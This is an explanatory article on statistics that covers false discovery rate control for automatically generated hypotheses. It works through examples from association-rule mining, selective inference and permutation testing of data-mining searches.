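# Controlling false discovery rates when automatically generating many statistical tests from one dataset

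## Why automatically generated tests produce false findings

In a study that runs many statistical tests, the false discovery rate is the share of findings that will, on average, be false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) defined it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* and gave a simple procedure that provably keeps it below a chosen level. Geneticists adopted it widely because one of their studies may test several hundred thousand DNA variants at once.

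Programs now also write many of the hypotheses. Data-mining software searches a table for attributes that occur together unusually often. AI research systems propose ideas and write the code to test them. Auditors who look for bias in a language model can let an algorithm choose the comparisons. A generated test is one whose hypothesis an algorithm proposed after analyzing data. Generated tests take almost no effort, so a search can run thousands of them, often on the same data that the hypotheses came from.

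### A single test

Suppose someone suspects that a coin is biased and flips it ten times. The null hypothesis is that the effect is absent, which here means that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, adds that this probability always depends on a specified statistical model. For the coin, the model is ten independent flips with equal chances of heads and tails.

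If a coin lands heads nine times in ten flips, the results at least as lopsided are 0, 1, 9 and 10 heads. These make up 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the p-value for the null hypothesis that the coin is fair is 0.021. Eight heads would have given 0.109. Researchers usually choose a significance level beforehand and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The usual level is 0.05, which Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) describe as quite arbitrary in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*. The level limits the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. It does not give the probability that the coin is fair after nine heads, which also depends on how common biased coins are. The Psychonomic Society's *The American Statistical Association statement on p-values* uses the same ten flips to criticise declaring the null hypothesis false whenever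 the p-value falls below 0.05.

Power is the probability that a procedure detects a real effect. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time is badly biased, but it gives nine or more heads in ten flips only 38% of the time, so this test will usually miss the bias. Tightening the significance level to 0.01 lowers the power to 11%, because only 0 or 10 heads would then count. Every method for suppressing false findings reduces power to some degree, and collecting more data is the main way to restore it.

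All of this assumes that the researcher chose the question before flipping the coin. Someone who flips first can look for a surplus of heads, a long run of tails or a regular alternation, and then test whichever feature stands out. Pre-registration guards against this by having the researcher file a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses and analysis before collecting or analysing the data. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes "testing" a hypothesis on the data that generated it as circular logic.

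### Many tests

With 1,000 true null hypotheses and a significance level of 0.05, the expected number of false positives is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. In Hämäläinen and Webb's example of a typical data-mining search, about 5,000 of 100,000 spurious patterns pass the test. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes a hypothetical automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight and produces roughly 100 chance findings.

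The chance of at least one false positive rises quickly with the number of tests. At a significance threshold of 0.05, a single test of a true null hypothesis avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. For twenty independent tests of true nulls, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For a hundred, it exceeds 99%. These percentages assume independence, but the expected number of false positives is the same however the tests are related, because expected values add. When tests overlap heavily, as they do if many variables measure nearly the same thing, false positives tend to occur together.

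At a given significance level, the share of findings that are false depends on how many of the tested hypotheses describe real effects. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses describe real effects and each test has 80% power, testing at the 0.05 level finds 80 real effects and about 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 describe real effects, the same tests find 8 of them and about 50 false ones, so 86% of the findings are wrong. An algorithm that proposes hypotheses indiscriminately pushes an analysis toward the second case, because most of the hypotheses it adds describe no real effect.

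### Two error rates

Benjamini and Hochberg tabulate the possible outcomes of m tests, m₀ of which have true null hypotheses. A discovery is a rejected null hypothesis.

| | Not rejected | Rejected (discovery) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis true | U | V | m₀ |
| Null hypothesis false | T | S | m − m₀ |
| Total | m − R | R | m |

The analyst sees R, the number of discoveries, but never V, the number of false ones. Error control therefore has to work through probabilities and averages:

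- The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery: FWER = P(V ≥ 1).
- The false discovery proportion is the share of the discoveries in one particular analysis that are false: FDP = V / max(R, 1). The maximum in the denominator makes the proportion zero when there are no discoveries.
- The false discovery rate is the expected value of that proportion over repetitions of the whole analysis: FDR = E[FDP].

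The FDR can never exceed the FWER. The FDP is 0 when V = 0 and at most 1 when V ≥ 1, so it is never larger than an indicator that equals 1 when there is a false discovery and 0 otherwise. The average of the FDP is the FDR, and the average of the indicator is P(V ≥ 1), which is the FWER.

When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the FWER. Every discovery is then false, so the FDP is 1 if there are any discoveries and 0 if there are none. A procedure with an FDR of at most 5% therefore makes no discoveries at least 95% of the time when applied to pure noise. When the data contain real effects, the two rates can differ greatly. For example, a procedure that always makes 100 discoveries, 5 of them false, has an FDR of 5% and an FWER of 100%.

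The FDR is an average, and an average of 5% is compatible with every discovery being false in one analysis out of twenty. Bounding the proportion of false discoveries in each analysis would be better, but Benjamini and Hochberg point out that nobody can guarantee this, because if every null hypothesis is true, a single rejection makes the proportion 100%.

The oldest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a significance level of 0.05, the threshold becomes 0.00005, and many real effects will fail to reach it. Hämäläinen and Webb prefer to control the FWER where a false discovery is intolerable, as in accepting a new medical treatment, and where most null hypotheses are probably true. For exploratory work with many candidate patterns, they prefer to control the FDR. This suits screening chemicals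 for possible drugs, where a few false leads waste some laboratory time, but too large a fraction of them would leave too little time to follow up the real ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg distinguish between two kinds of medical trial. When a trial compares several new treatments with a standard one and the researcher chooses among those that beat it, one false discovery can lead to the wrong choice, so the FWER is the right target. When a trial compares one treatment with a control on many outcomes, they argue that a few false rejections don't change the overall conclusion, so controlling the FDR is enough. This argument assumes that the outcomes carry similar weight, because a single false finding about mortality could overturn the conclusion.

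### Multiplicity and selection

Multiplicity and selection are different problems, though people often treat them as one. Multiplicity means that an analyst ran many tests, so some p-values are small by chance. Selection means that the analyst or the program chose a hypothesis because it looked good in the same data used to test it. *Selective Inference* (Benjamini, 2020) links the two closely, since selection requires many opportunities to select from, but they damage different parts of an analysis.

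Multiplicity can occur without selection. If a researcher pre-registers 1,000 hypotheses, tests them all and reports them all, each p-value keeps its usual meaning, and only the significance cut-off needs adjusting for the number of tests.

Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it can produce a false finding even when there is only one test. Biologists who study individual cells often let an algorithm sort the cells into clusters by gene activity, then test whether a given gene differs between two clusters. The test will very likely show a difference even if all the cells are of one type, because the algorithm drew the boundary where the cells differed. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated this situation with no real groups in the data. The standard 90% confidence interval for the difference between clusters, which should contain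 the true value in 90% of repetitions, contained it in only 37%. A Bonferroni correction would not help, because it divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here is one.

Their simulation of the "winner's curse" shows that generated tests are least reliable on datasets with the least to find. The analyst measures many candidates, keeps the one with the highest score and computes an ordinary 90% interval for its true value. When no candidate had any real effect, fewer than 1% of the intervals contained that value. When the real effects were strong, 89% did, because the search nearly always picked the candidate that was truly best.

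Correcting for every candidate helps a good deal, but Neufeld and colleagues think it falls short. They simulated one candidate with a real effect among others with none, and applied the Bonferroni correction to all of them. The corrected intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the selected candidate had no effect. An analyst who selects such a candidate has picked the wrong one and is also too confident about the size of its effect. Neufeld and colleagues therefore want guarantees that hold for whichever hypothesis is selected from the data. They concede that other statisticians are content with the overall figure, and that the stricter guarantee can eliminate nearly all the statistical power.

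### Why correcting the reported tests is not enough

Correcting only for the tests that reach the final write-up is common but inadequate. Suppose a program tests 1,000 true null hypotheses and reports the ten with the smallest p-values. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests sets the threshold at 0.005. About five of the 1,000 p-values will fall below that by chance, so about half of the reported findings will pass, all of them false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard rule for bounding the FDR, does worse when applied to only these ten p-values, and would typically declare all ten significant. Both corrections fail because they are applied as if only ten tests had been run, when the ten p-values were selected as the smallest of 1,000.

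Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, deliberately made the same mistake with real hospital records and star signs. They randomly split the 10.7 million adult residents of Ontario into two halves. In the first half, working from the most common diagnosis down, they found the star sign with the highest admission rate for each diagnosis and tested it against the other eleven combined. They stopped when every sign had at least two significant diagnoses. By then they had tested 223 diagnoses and found 72 significant results, of which they kept 24 to test in the second half.

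Picking the top sign had already invalidated each p-value. If star signs are unrelated to health, any one sign has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant excess in a two-sided test at 0.05. The chance that the highest of twelve signs shows one is about 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. The search found a significant top sign for 32% of the diagnoses, much closer to 26% than to the nominal 5%.

Correcting for the 24 reported associations gives a threshold of 0.0021. Two pass, Taurus with diverticula of the intestine (p = 0.0006) and Pisces with heart failure (p = 0.0013), but neither was significant in the other half of the population. Austin and colleagues count 14,718 implicit comparisons in the search, which allows for every pair of signs, and no association passes the corresponding threshold. Their count is high, but none would pass even with one test per diagnosis. Those 223 tests would give a threshold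 of 0.00022, and the smallest p-value in the search was 0.0003.

The Taurus finding is harmless because nobody believes in medical astrology, but more plausible findings spread further. Benjamini describes a study that tested more than 100 foods for a link to prostate cancer and named three in its abstract: tomatoes, tomato sauce and pizza. Other papers have cited it close to 2,000 times, and four of six later meta-analyses were inconclusive. Readers of that study could at least see how many foods the researchers had tested. Readers can't see how many tests were run when the unreported ones are spread over many papers or were never shared.

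Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, identified 341 papers that each used data from a large US health survey to link a single factor to a health condition. An average of 4 such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024, a rise they connect with AI-assisted workflows. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a factor associated with depression, and none corrected for false discoveries. When Suchak and colleagues corrected the 28 results together, 13 remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction covered only published associations, and the survey's latest round has more than 700 variables that could have been tested. Some papers also used only part of the available years without explaining why, so their researchers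 may have tried other ranges of years and not reported the results.

### The order of work

Ordinary pre-registration cannot list hypotheses that a program has not yet generated, but an analyst can still fix the search procedure in advance. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends a similar approach for exploratory studies, where researchers can register their data preparation and analysis steps without a hypothesis to confirm. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require pre-registration. Even on that view, the calculation has to account for how the hypothesis was generated.

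The analyst therefore starts by stating each null hypothesis precisely and counting the search space, meaning all the hypotheses the algorithm could have proposed, including those it never reported. The analyst then computes p-values that account for the search, for instance by using data withheld from the algorithm. Only then does the analyst choose a cut-off, because the standard cut-off rules assume that the p-values are valid. In Sargsyan's words, "No amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value." Finally, the analyst reports the surviving discoveries and the size of the search that produced them.

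## Stating the null hypotheses and counting the tests

Data-mining programs usually write their hypotheses in a fixed form. The best-known form is the association rule X → y, which means that records with X tend to have y. The left side, X, is a set of one or more items, such as products in a shopping basket or entries on a medical form. The right side, y, is usually a single item. The coverage of a rule is the number of records that contain X, and its support is the number that contain both X and y. Its confidence is support divided by coverage, which is the share of records with X that also have y.

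The original mining method reports every rule whose support and confidence exceed thresholds that the user sets. Neither threshold accounts for how common y is overall. *Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) describes an extreme case, a dataset of forest areas with 40 yes-or-no columns for soil type, only one of which is "yes" for any area. A rule such as "not soil type 3 → not soil type 7" has very high support and confidence. But ruling out type 3 makes type 7 slightly more likely, so the association is negative. The 197,183,686 rules with the highest support were all of this kind.

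### Choosing the null hypothesis

The simplest null hypothesis for a rule is independence, meaning that y is no more common among records with X than in the data as a whole. Keeping only the rules for which this hypothesis is rejected removes the soil-type rules but leaves many that most readers would call false.

Webb's example starts from a real association, {pregnant} → oedema (swelling caused by trapped fluid), and adds an irrelevant item to get {pregnant, data miner} → oedema. Pregnant data miners do have oedema more often than people in general, because they are pregnant. Independence is therefore false for the longer rule, and rejecting it is not a statistical error. But a reader will wrongly take the rule to mean that data mining affects the risk of oedema.

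A better null hypothesis for the longer rule is that it does not improve on the shorter one, so that oedema is equally common among pregnant people whether or not they are data miners. Suppose that 200 people break down as follows:

| | Oedema | No oedema | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant data miners | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Other pregnant people | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Everyone else | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

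Fisher's exact test holds the totals fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce an overlap at least as large as the observed one. To test independence, it uses all 200 people. If the 28 cases of oedema were spread at random, the probability of at least five falling among the eight pregnant data miners would be 0.0016, so the test rejects independence.

To test for improvement, the analyst keeps only the 40 pregnant people, 20 of whom have oedema. If data mining is irrelevant, any eight of the 40 are equally likely to be the data miners. The probability that exactly k of the eight have oedema is C(20, k) × C(20, 8 − k) / C(40, 8), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Summing this from k = 5 to 8 gives a p-value of 0.35, so there is no evidence that data mining adds anything.

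Requiring the longer rule to have higher confidence than the shorter one would not have excluded it, since its confidence is 62.5% and the shorter rule's is 50%. Webb points out that almost half of all useless additions to a rule may raise its confidence by chance.

Adding items to the left side of a rule increases the number of simpler rules to compare it against. Webb requires each rule to pass a comparison with every version that drops one item, and with the overall frequency of y. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) explains why these comparisons need no correction among themselves. For a useless rule, the null hypothesis is true in at least one comparison, so the chance of passing them all cannot exceed the chance of wrongly passing that one. The correction therefore needs to account only for the number of rules.

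Whether a longer rule counts as an improvement can also depend on its purpose. Hämäläinen and Webb take 100 records, 50 of which have y. A short rule covers 60 records, including all 50 with y. Adding an item to the rule narrows its coverage to 30 records, all with y. The confidence rises from 83% to 100%, and the p-value for improvement is 0.0004, but the longer rule misses 20 of the records with y. Someone who wants a group that is certain to have y should prefer the longer rule. For someone who wants to separate the records with y from the rest, the shorter rule is better by Hämäläinen and Webb's test, and the longer one is superfluous.

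### By-products of a real effect

One real association can make very many related rules significant. If a dataset has 100 items and two of them are associated, the rule that links them has 156,947 longer versions with one, two or three of the other 98 items added to the left side. Even if all 98 are irrelevant, independence is false for all of these versions. Hämäläinen and Webb warn that if one group of genes causes a disease, a search will also find that group combined with coincidental genes, and doctors might then offer preventive care only to patients with the full combination.

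Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, planted a single rule in 2,000 otherwise random records. Many other rules then had low p-values, including fragments of the planted rule and longer versions of it. Liu and colleagues note that if every rule except the planted one counted as false, the FDR of every correction method would be close to 1.

They instead recalculate each rule's p-value as if the planted effect were absent. Suppose half of all records belong to a class c, and the planted rule covers 400 records, 80% of them in c. Another rule covers 300 records, 210 of them in c, which is highly significant. But it shares 200 records with the planted rule, and 160 of those are in c. Without the planted effect, only about 100 of them would be, so the second rule's count in c would fall from 210 to about 150, half of the records it covers. The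 second rule is therefore a by-product, because its significance came entirely from the overlap. A significant rule counts as a false positive if it is still significant after this adjustment, or if it shares no records with the planted rule.

This definition does not quite match the null hypothesis of the test. In one setting, 70% of the records covered by the planted rule were in its class. There, a correction meant to hold the FWER at 5% produced at least one false positive in half of the datasets, though only about one per dataset on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that planting a rule distorts the rest of the data. If the planted rule covers 280 of the 1,000 records in class c, along with 120 others, then only 45% of the remaining 1,600 records are in c. Patterns among those records may really be associated with the class, in which case the test is right to reject independence.

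By-products make the FDR harder to interpret, because they enlarge the denominator of the false discovery proportion. Suppose a program tests 10,000 rules and one real effect makes 95 overlapping rules significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure loosens its p-value cut-off as the number of discoveries grows. With 100 discoveries and a target FDR of 5%, the cut-off is 100 × 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.0005. About five of the other 9,905 rules will have p-values below that by chance, so 5% of the discoveries are false, as intended. But a reader who recognises the 95 rules as a single effect has one real finding and five false ones. If the program had tested only one version of the real effect, the cut-off would have been at most about 0.00001, and the list would usually have contained no false findings.

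A false discovery can also lead to other, related false discoveries. In simulations by Webb, only 124 of 24,500 runs produced any false discoveries, but those runs produced 293 in total.

Testing for improvement removes most of the longer by-products, but other kinds need their own checks:

- **Identical coverage.** {pregnant} → oedema and {pregnant, female} → oedema cover exactly the same records, so they are one hypothesis written in two ways. Liu and colleagues keep one rule from each such group.
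- **Fragments of a longer rule.** Hämäläinen and Webb describe a check that sets aside the records containing the longer rule's extra items and then tests the fragment again.
- **Correlated variables.** A by-product may have no items in common with the real rule. The analyst can split the records by whether they satisfy the real rule's left side and test whether the suspected by-product still holds within each part.

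### Counting the search space

Programs normally discard infrequent rules before testing, but the correction for multiple tests should still count them, because some rules pass the frequency filter by chance. Webb gives an example with 10,000 random records of 100 unrelated yes-or-no variables, where both values of each variable are equally likely. Every rule is therefore false, and values of any two variables should occur together in about 2,500 records. In one such dataset, 12 rules had a support above 2,600.

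A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests sets the significance level at 0.05 / 12 = 0.00417. Two of the 12 rules pass, both with a p-value of 0.00112. They may be the same pair of values written in both directions, since Fisher's test gives A → B and B → A the same p-value. The correction has to use the number of rules before filtering, even though the frequency filter carried out no significance tests. The filter selected pairs that were unusually frequent by chance, and the number of such pairs depends on how many rules there were to begin with.

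There are 200 possible right sides, one for each value of each variable. Each can be paired with either value of any of the other 99 variables, which gives 200 × 198 = 39,600 rules with a single item on the left. Correcting for those rules alone sets the significance level at 0.0000013, which is strict enough to reject both of the false rules. With up to four items on the left, there are 1.23 × 10¹⁰ rules and the level falls to 4.06 × 10⁻¹².

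For shopping baskets the formula is simpler. With m products and at most L of them on the left, the number of possible rules is

m × [C(m − 1, 1) + C(m − 1, 2) + … + C(m − 1, L)].

The first factor counts the choices for y, and the bracket counts the sets of other products that could go on the left. One retail dataset has 16,470 products, so with up to five on the left there are 1.66 × 10²³ possible rules, which makes the corrected significance level 3.01 × 10⁻²⁵.

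Some rules pass a Bonferroni-corrected significance level, although Webb suspects that data miners had ignored the correction because they assumed nothing could. Among the frequent, high-confidence rules in the retail data, 3,315 passed the improvement test at the uncorrected 0.05 level and 51 passed at the corrected one. A later search with different settings and at most four products on the left found 5,088 rules that passed a corrected level of 9.90 × 10⁻²². Rules can pass such a low level because a strong association in 88,162 shopping baskets can have an even smaller p-value.

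A larger search space can still reduce the number of discoveries. When Webb allowed only one product on the left, 65 of the frequent, high-confidence retail rules survived the correction, compared with 51 when up to five were allowed. Restricting the search can therefore help, but the analyst has to choose the restriction before seeing the results. An analyst who tries several restrictions and keeps the one that yields the most discoveries could end up choosing the one that produces the most false discoveries.

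Existing software does not always count this way. STUCCO, a program that looks for differences between groups, first discards every rule whose support is close to what independence predicts, then bases its correction on the number of rules it tests. Webb considers this unsound because the discarding selects the rules most likely to pass the test.

All of these counts require the program to have a fixed grammar for its rules. A program that writes hypotheses in free text has no such grammar, and an analyst who cannot bound the search space cannot correct for it directly. Testing on held-out data avoids this problem because the correction then needs to cover only the hypotheses that the search selected.

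### Recovering power

Some hypotheses can never become significant, however strong the association is. Liu and colleagues describe a pattern that covers five of 1,000 records, when half of all the records belong to the class of interest. Even if all five are in the class, the two-sided p-value is 0.062. A test that cannot reject its null hypothesis cannot produce a false discovery, so the correction does not need to count it. Statisticians call such hypotheses untestable, and leaving them out is known as Tarone's trick.

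The smallest p-value a hypothesis could reach depends only on the totals. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the formula for Fisher's test as C(n₁, λ) / C(N, λ), where N is the number of records, n₁ is the number in the class and λ is the number the pattern covers. Hämäläinen and Webb use an example with 20 records, of which 10 have A and 4 have B. The association is strongest when all four B records are among the ten with A, which gives a p-value of C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 = 0.043. This can be significant at the 0.05 level if it is the only test, but with two tests the Bonferroni level is 0.025, which this test can never reach.

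The second test can then use a looser threshold, but not the full 0.05, because at 0.05 the first hypothesis would become testable again. Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility*, define the threshold as the largest σ for which

σ × (number of hypotheses whose smallest possible p-value is at most σ) ≤ α,

where α is the target FWER. In this example, if the other hypothesis can reach a much smaller p-value, σ can rise from 0.025 to just under 0.043.

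The gain is much larger when most patterns are rare. Suppose a program considers a million patterns in 1,000 records, half of which are in the class. The plain Bonferroni threshold is 0.00000005. If only 1,000 of the patterns cover 15 or more records, the threshold can be 0.00005, a thousand times looser. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.000056 for a pattern that covers 14 records and 0.000027 for one that covers 15, so only those 1,000 patterns are testable at that threshold.

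The Limitless Arity Multiple-testing Procedure (LAMP) combines this idea with a fast search for frequent patterns. "Limitless arity" means that a pattern can include any number of factors. *Elucidation of the Strongest Predictors of Cardiovascular Events* used LAMP on records of heart-failure patients, where M clinical factors give 2ᴹ candidate combinations.

The smaller count is valid only if the excluded hypotheses could not have reached significance, or if the analyst excluded them without using the outcome. *Predicting heart failure onset in the general population* searched for combinations of up to four clinical variables and multiplied each p-value by 470,700, the number of t-tests that LAMP generated. The study's 288 variables would give about 285 million such combinations. Restricting the search in advance to variables that treatment can change would justify a smaller count. Tarone's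 trick would not justify one for the t-tests themselves, because it needs a discrete test with a known smallest p-value, which an ordinary t-test does not have.

Another way to recover power is to divide the permitted error unevenly. Webb (2008), in *Layered Critical Values*, assigns different significance levels to different parts of the search space. In the version that Hämäläinen and Webb describe, each length of rule gets an equal share of α, and the rules of that length divide the share among themselves:

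α_L = α / (L_max × S_L).

Here S_L is the number of possible rules of length L, and L_max is the number of lengths. The levels still sum to α over all rules, so the FWER guarantee holds. For the 100 random variables, with length measured by the number of items on the left, one-item rules get a level of 0.0000003, about 78,000 times looser than the uniform level. Four-item rules get a level about four times stricter than the uniform level. This allocation helps if most real effects are simple, but hurts if the strongest effect involves a complicated combination.

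An analyst can also filter out unpromising hypotheses before testing and correct only for the rest. One suggested condition for doing this safely, reported by Hämäläinen and Webb, is that the filtering statistic and the test statistic should be independent when the null hypothesis is true. Filtering Webb's 12 rules by support fails this condition because Fisher's test also evaluates support. If every rule has the same right side, such as a diagnosis, filtering on coverage is safe because coverage does not depend on who has the diagnosis. Similarly, in a study that compares gene activity between patients and healthy people, the analyst could discard genes that barely vary across the whole sample, as long as the calculation ignores who is a patient. Discarding genes because their averages in the two groups are similar would fail the condition, as filtering the 12 rules by support does.

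## Computing p-values by repeating the search on randomised data

Some corrections depend on the number of hypotheses in the search space, which the analyst may not know, and they treat near-identical hypotheses as separate chances of error. An analyst can avoid both problems by repeating the whole search on null datasets, which are copies of the data randomised to remove the association under test. If the search regularly finds equally good results in these copies, the result from the real data is unremarkable, however small its ordinary p-value.

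The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the whole search in advance, including its filters and the score that ranks its results.
2. Run the search on the real data and record the best score.
3. Make a null dataset, for example by shuffling the outcome column.
4. Run the same search on the null dataset and record its best score, whichever hypothesis that score belongs to.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are R null scores, and let b be the number that are at least as good as the real one.
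6. Report the p-value (b + 1) / (R + 1).

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real dataset. If there is nothing to find, the real data are one more random arrangement, and their best score is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 scores. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is then at most 5%. Without the added 1s, a real score that beat every null score would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of null datasets can justify.

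The procedure does not require counting hypotheses, so it also works for a search with no fixed grammar. But the program has to rerun every step that shaped the result on each null dataset. If a person dropped some variables after looking at the real data, the program does not repeat that choice on the null datasets, so the p-value does not account for it.

### The best of 100 noise variables

Suppose a dataset records an outcome and 100 other variables for 200 people, and all the variables are independent random noise. A program picks the variable most correlated with the outcome and finds a correlation of 0.20. The ordinary p-value for that correlation is 0.0045, which looks convincing.

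The analyst now shuffles the outcome 999 times and reruns the search each time. In a shuffled dataset, any one variable has a 0.0045 probability of reaching a correlation of 0.20 in either direction. The chance that at least one of the 100 variables does so is 1 − 0.9955¹⁰⁰, or 36%. About 363 of the 999 shuffled datasets will have a best correlation at least as strong as the real one, so the p-value is about (363 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.364.

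By contrast, only about one null dataset in 25,000 would contain a correlation of 0.35 or stronger. Probably none of the 999 would, so the p-value would be 0.001.

The repeated-search p-value also accounts for overlap between the variables. If all 100 were copies of one variable, the search would in effect make only one comparison. About 0.45% of the null datasets would then reach 0.20, so the repeated-search p-value would be close to the ordinary 0.0045. A Bonferroni correction would still multiply 0.0045 by 100, giving 0.45. The repeated search reflects the overlap because shuffling only the outcome preserves the relationships among the other variables.

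### Testing more than the best result

An analyst usually wants to test the runners-up as well. The Westfall-Young minimum-p method, which Hämäläinen and Webb describe, compares every hypothesis with the best result of each null search. The adjusted p-value of hypothesis i is

P(smallest p-value in the search ≤ pᵢ, if every null hypothesis is true),

and the analyst estimates it from the share of null datasets whose smallest p-value is at most pᵢ. Rejecting the hypotheses whose adjusted p-value is at most α keeps the FWER at α, under a condition that comes up below. A "step-down" version gains some power by leaving out hypotheses it has already rejected when it computes the minimum for the next one.

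The method can use raw scores instead of p-values, but only if the scores are comparable. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen point out in *Expect the Unexpected* that large effects arise by chance more often in small groups. If a search ranks groups by effect size alone, tiny groups will dominate the null maxima and hide a moderate effect in a large group. Converting each score to a p-value first removes most of this imbalance.

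The main drawback is computing time. Hämäläinen and Webb report that full permutation testing is often infeasible for pattern mining, and that even faster approximations can need too much time or memory.

### Searches that report a varying number of patterns

Many data-mining programs report every pattern above a threshold, so the length of the list changes from one dataset to the next. Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga (2009), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery*, define two p-values for this situation. Both compare a reported pattern x with the patterns that the same program reports from R null datasets and from the real one:

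- The **sample-based** p-value takes, for each dataset, the share of its reported patterns that score at least as high as x. It then averages these shares over all R + 1 datasets.
- The **pool-based** p-value puts the reported patterns from all the datasets into one pool and takes the share of the pool that scores at least as high as x.

The two p-values differ when some null datasets produce much longer lists than others. Suppose the program reports ten patterns from the real data, and x is the best of them. Of 99 null datasets, 90 produce ten patterns each, none as good as x. The other nine produce 100 patterns each, two of which are as good as x. The sample-based p-value is (9 × 0.02 + 0.1) / 100 = 0.0028, where the 0.1 is x's share of the ten real patterns. The pool-based p-value is (18 + 1) / (900 + 900 + 10) = 0.0105, which is higher because the nine long lists make up about half the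 pool.

Hanhijärvi and colleagues then apply Holm's correction, which is more powerful than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example, x passes at the 0.05 level with the sample-based p-value but not with the pool-based one.

Here m counts only the patterns reported from the real data. That count would be too small for ordinary p-values, but these p-values already account for the selection because every pattern in the comparison passed the same filter.

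The correction is valid if the search has what Hanhijärvi and colleagues call the minP-property. In a null dataset, let N be the number of reported patterns and p_min the smallest of their p-values. The property requires that

P(N × p_min ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

It always holds if the program reports the same number of patterns every time, such as the top ten. It can fail if the program tends to report fewer patterns when scores are extreme, because the correction is milder when there are fewer patterns.

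Hanhijärvi and colleagues construct a search that breaks the rule. With probability 4/5 it reports one pattern, with a p-value spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. With probability 1/5 it reports two, one with a p-value below 0.1 and one above. At t = 0.6 the probability is 4/5 × 5/9 + 1/5 = 29/45, or 0.644, which is above the allowed 0.6. But the violation is harmless at the usual levels. At t = 0.05 only the two-pattern lists can contribute, and the probability is exactly 0.05.

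To check the property, the analyst computes N × p_min for each null dataset and plots the share of values at or below t against t. The curve should not rise above the diagonal by more than a small sampling error. Hanhijärvi and colleagues ran this check on searches for rules, sets of items that often occur together, and recurring fragments of chemical structures, and found no serious violation.

They prove that if the minP-property holds, Holm's correction keeps the FWER at or below α. The proof assumes that the program always reports at least one pattern and that there are enough null datasets to ignore sampling error.

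Holm's correction also keeps the FDR at or below α, because the FDR never exceeds the FWER. The theorem does not cover more lenient procedures that control only the FDR. Hanhijärvi and colleagues expect that such a procedure could replace Holm's correction and suggest Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter version of BH that is valid under any dependence between tests, but they leave the proof to future work. The standard FDR theorems assume a fixed list of hypotheses, whereas here the data determine both the list and its length.

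Hanhijärvi and colleagues review a practical alternative, which is to estimate the FDR instead of bounding it. The analyst divides the average number of patterns found in null datasets by the number found in the real data. In their experiments, a small dataset called Paleo produced 9,004 frequent rules, against an average of 577 in null datasets, so the estimate would be 6%. The 88,162 shopping baskets that Webb also used produced 4,148 rules, against an average of 2,704, so the estimate would be 65%. These figures apply to rules that have passed only a frequency threshold. The estimates carry no guarantee, and the method treats every by-product of a real effect as a true discovery.

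### What to randomise

The way the analyst randomises the data determines the null hypothesis. For a table of yes-or-no items, the main choices are:

| Randomisation | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcome column | All relationships among the other columns | Any link between the outcome and the other columns |
| Shuffle every column separately | How common each item is | All associations |
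| Swap randomisation | How common each item is, and how many items each row has | Associations that these totals do not explain |

Swap randomisation finds two rows that each contain an item the other lacks, swaps those two items between the rows, and repeats this many times. Each swap leaves every row and column total unchanged.

Preserving the row totals matters when some rows are much fuller than others. For example, a dataset might contain 100 large shopping baskets and 900 small ones. Two products each appear in half of the large baskets and 5% of the small ones, independently of each other within each group. Each product is then in 95 baskets, and about 27 baskets contain both. Shuffling the columns separately would leave only about nine baskets with both, so the products would look strongly associated in the original data. The extra overlap arises only because large baskets contain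 more of everything, and swap randomisation accounts for this by preserving the size of each basket.

The choice of randomisation method considerably changed the results of Hanhijärvi and colleagues. In the shopping data, 1,384 sets of products passed the frequency threshold. Shuffling the columns produced an average of 860 such sets, while swap randomisation produced 1,615, more than in the real data. Swap randomisation also led to fewer significant patterns.

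A null dataset should also be one that could have occurred. Hanhijärvi and colleagues randomised chemical structures by swapping the ends of bonds between atoms, which preserves each atom's number of bonds. They acknowledge that the resulting molecules may violate the laws of physics. A pattern in the real data could then appear significant merely because it is chemically possible.

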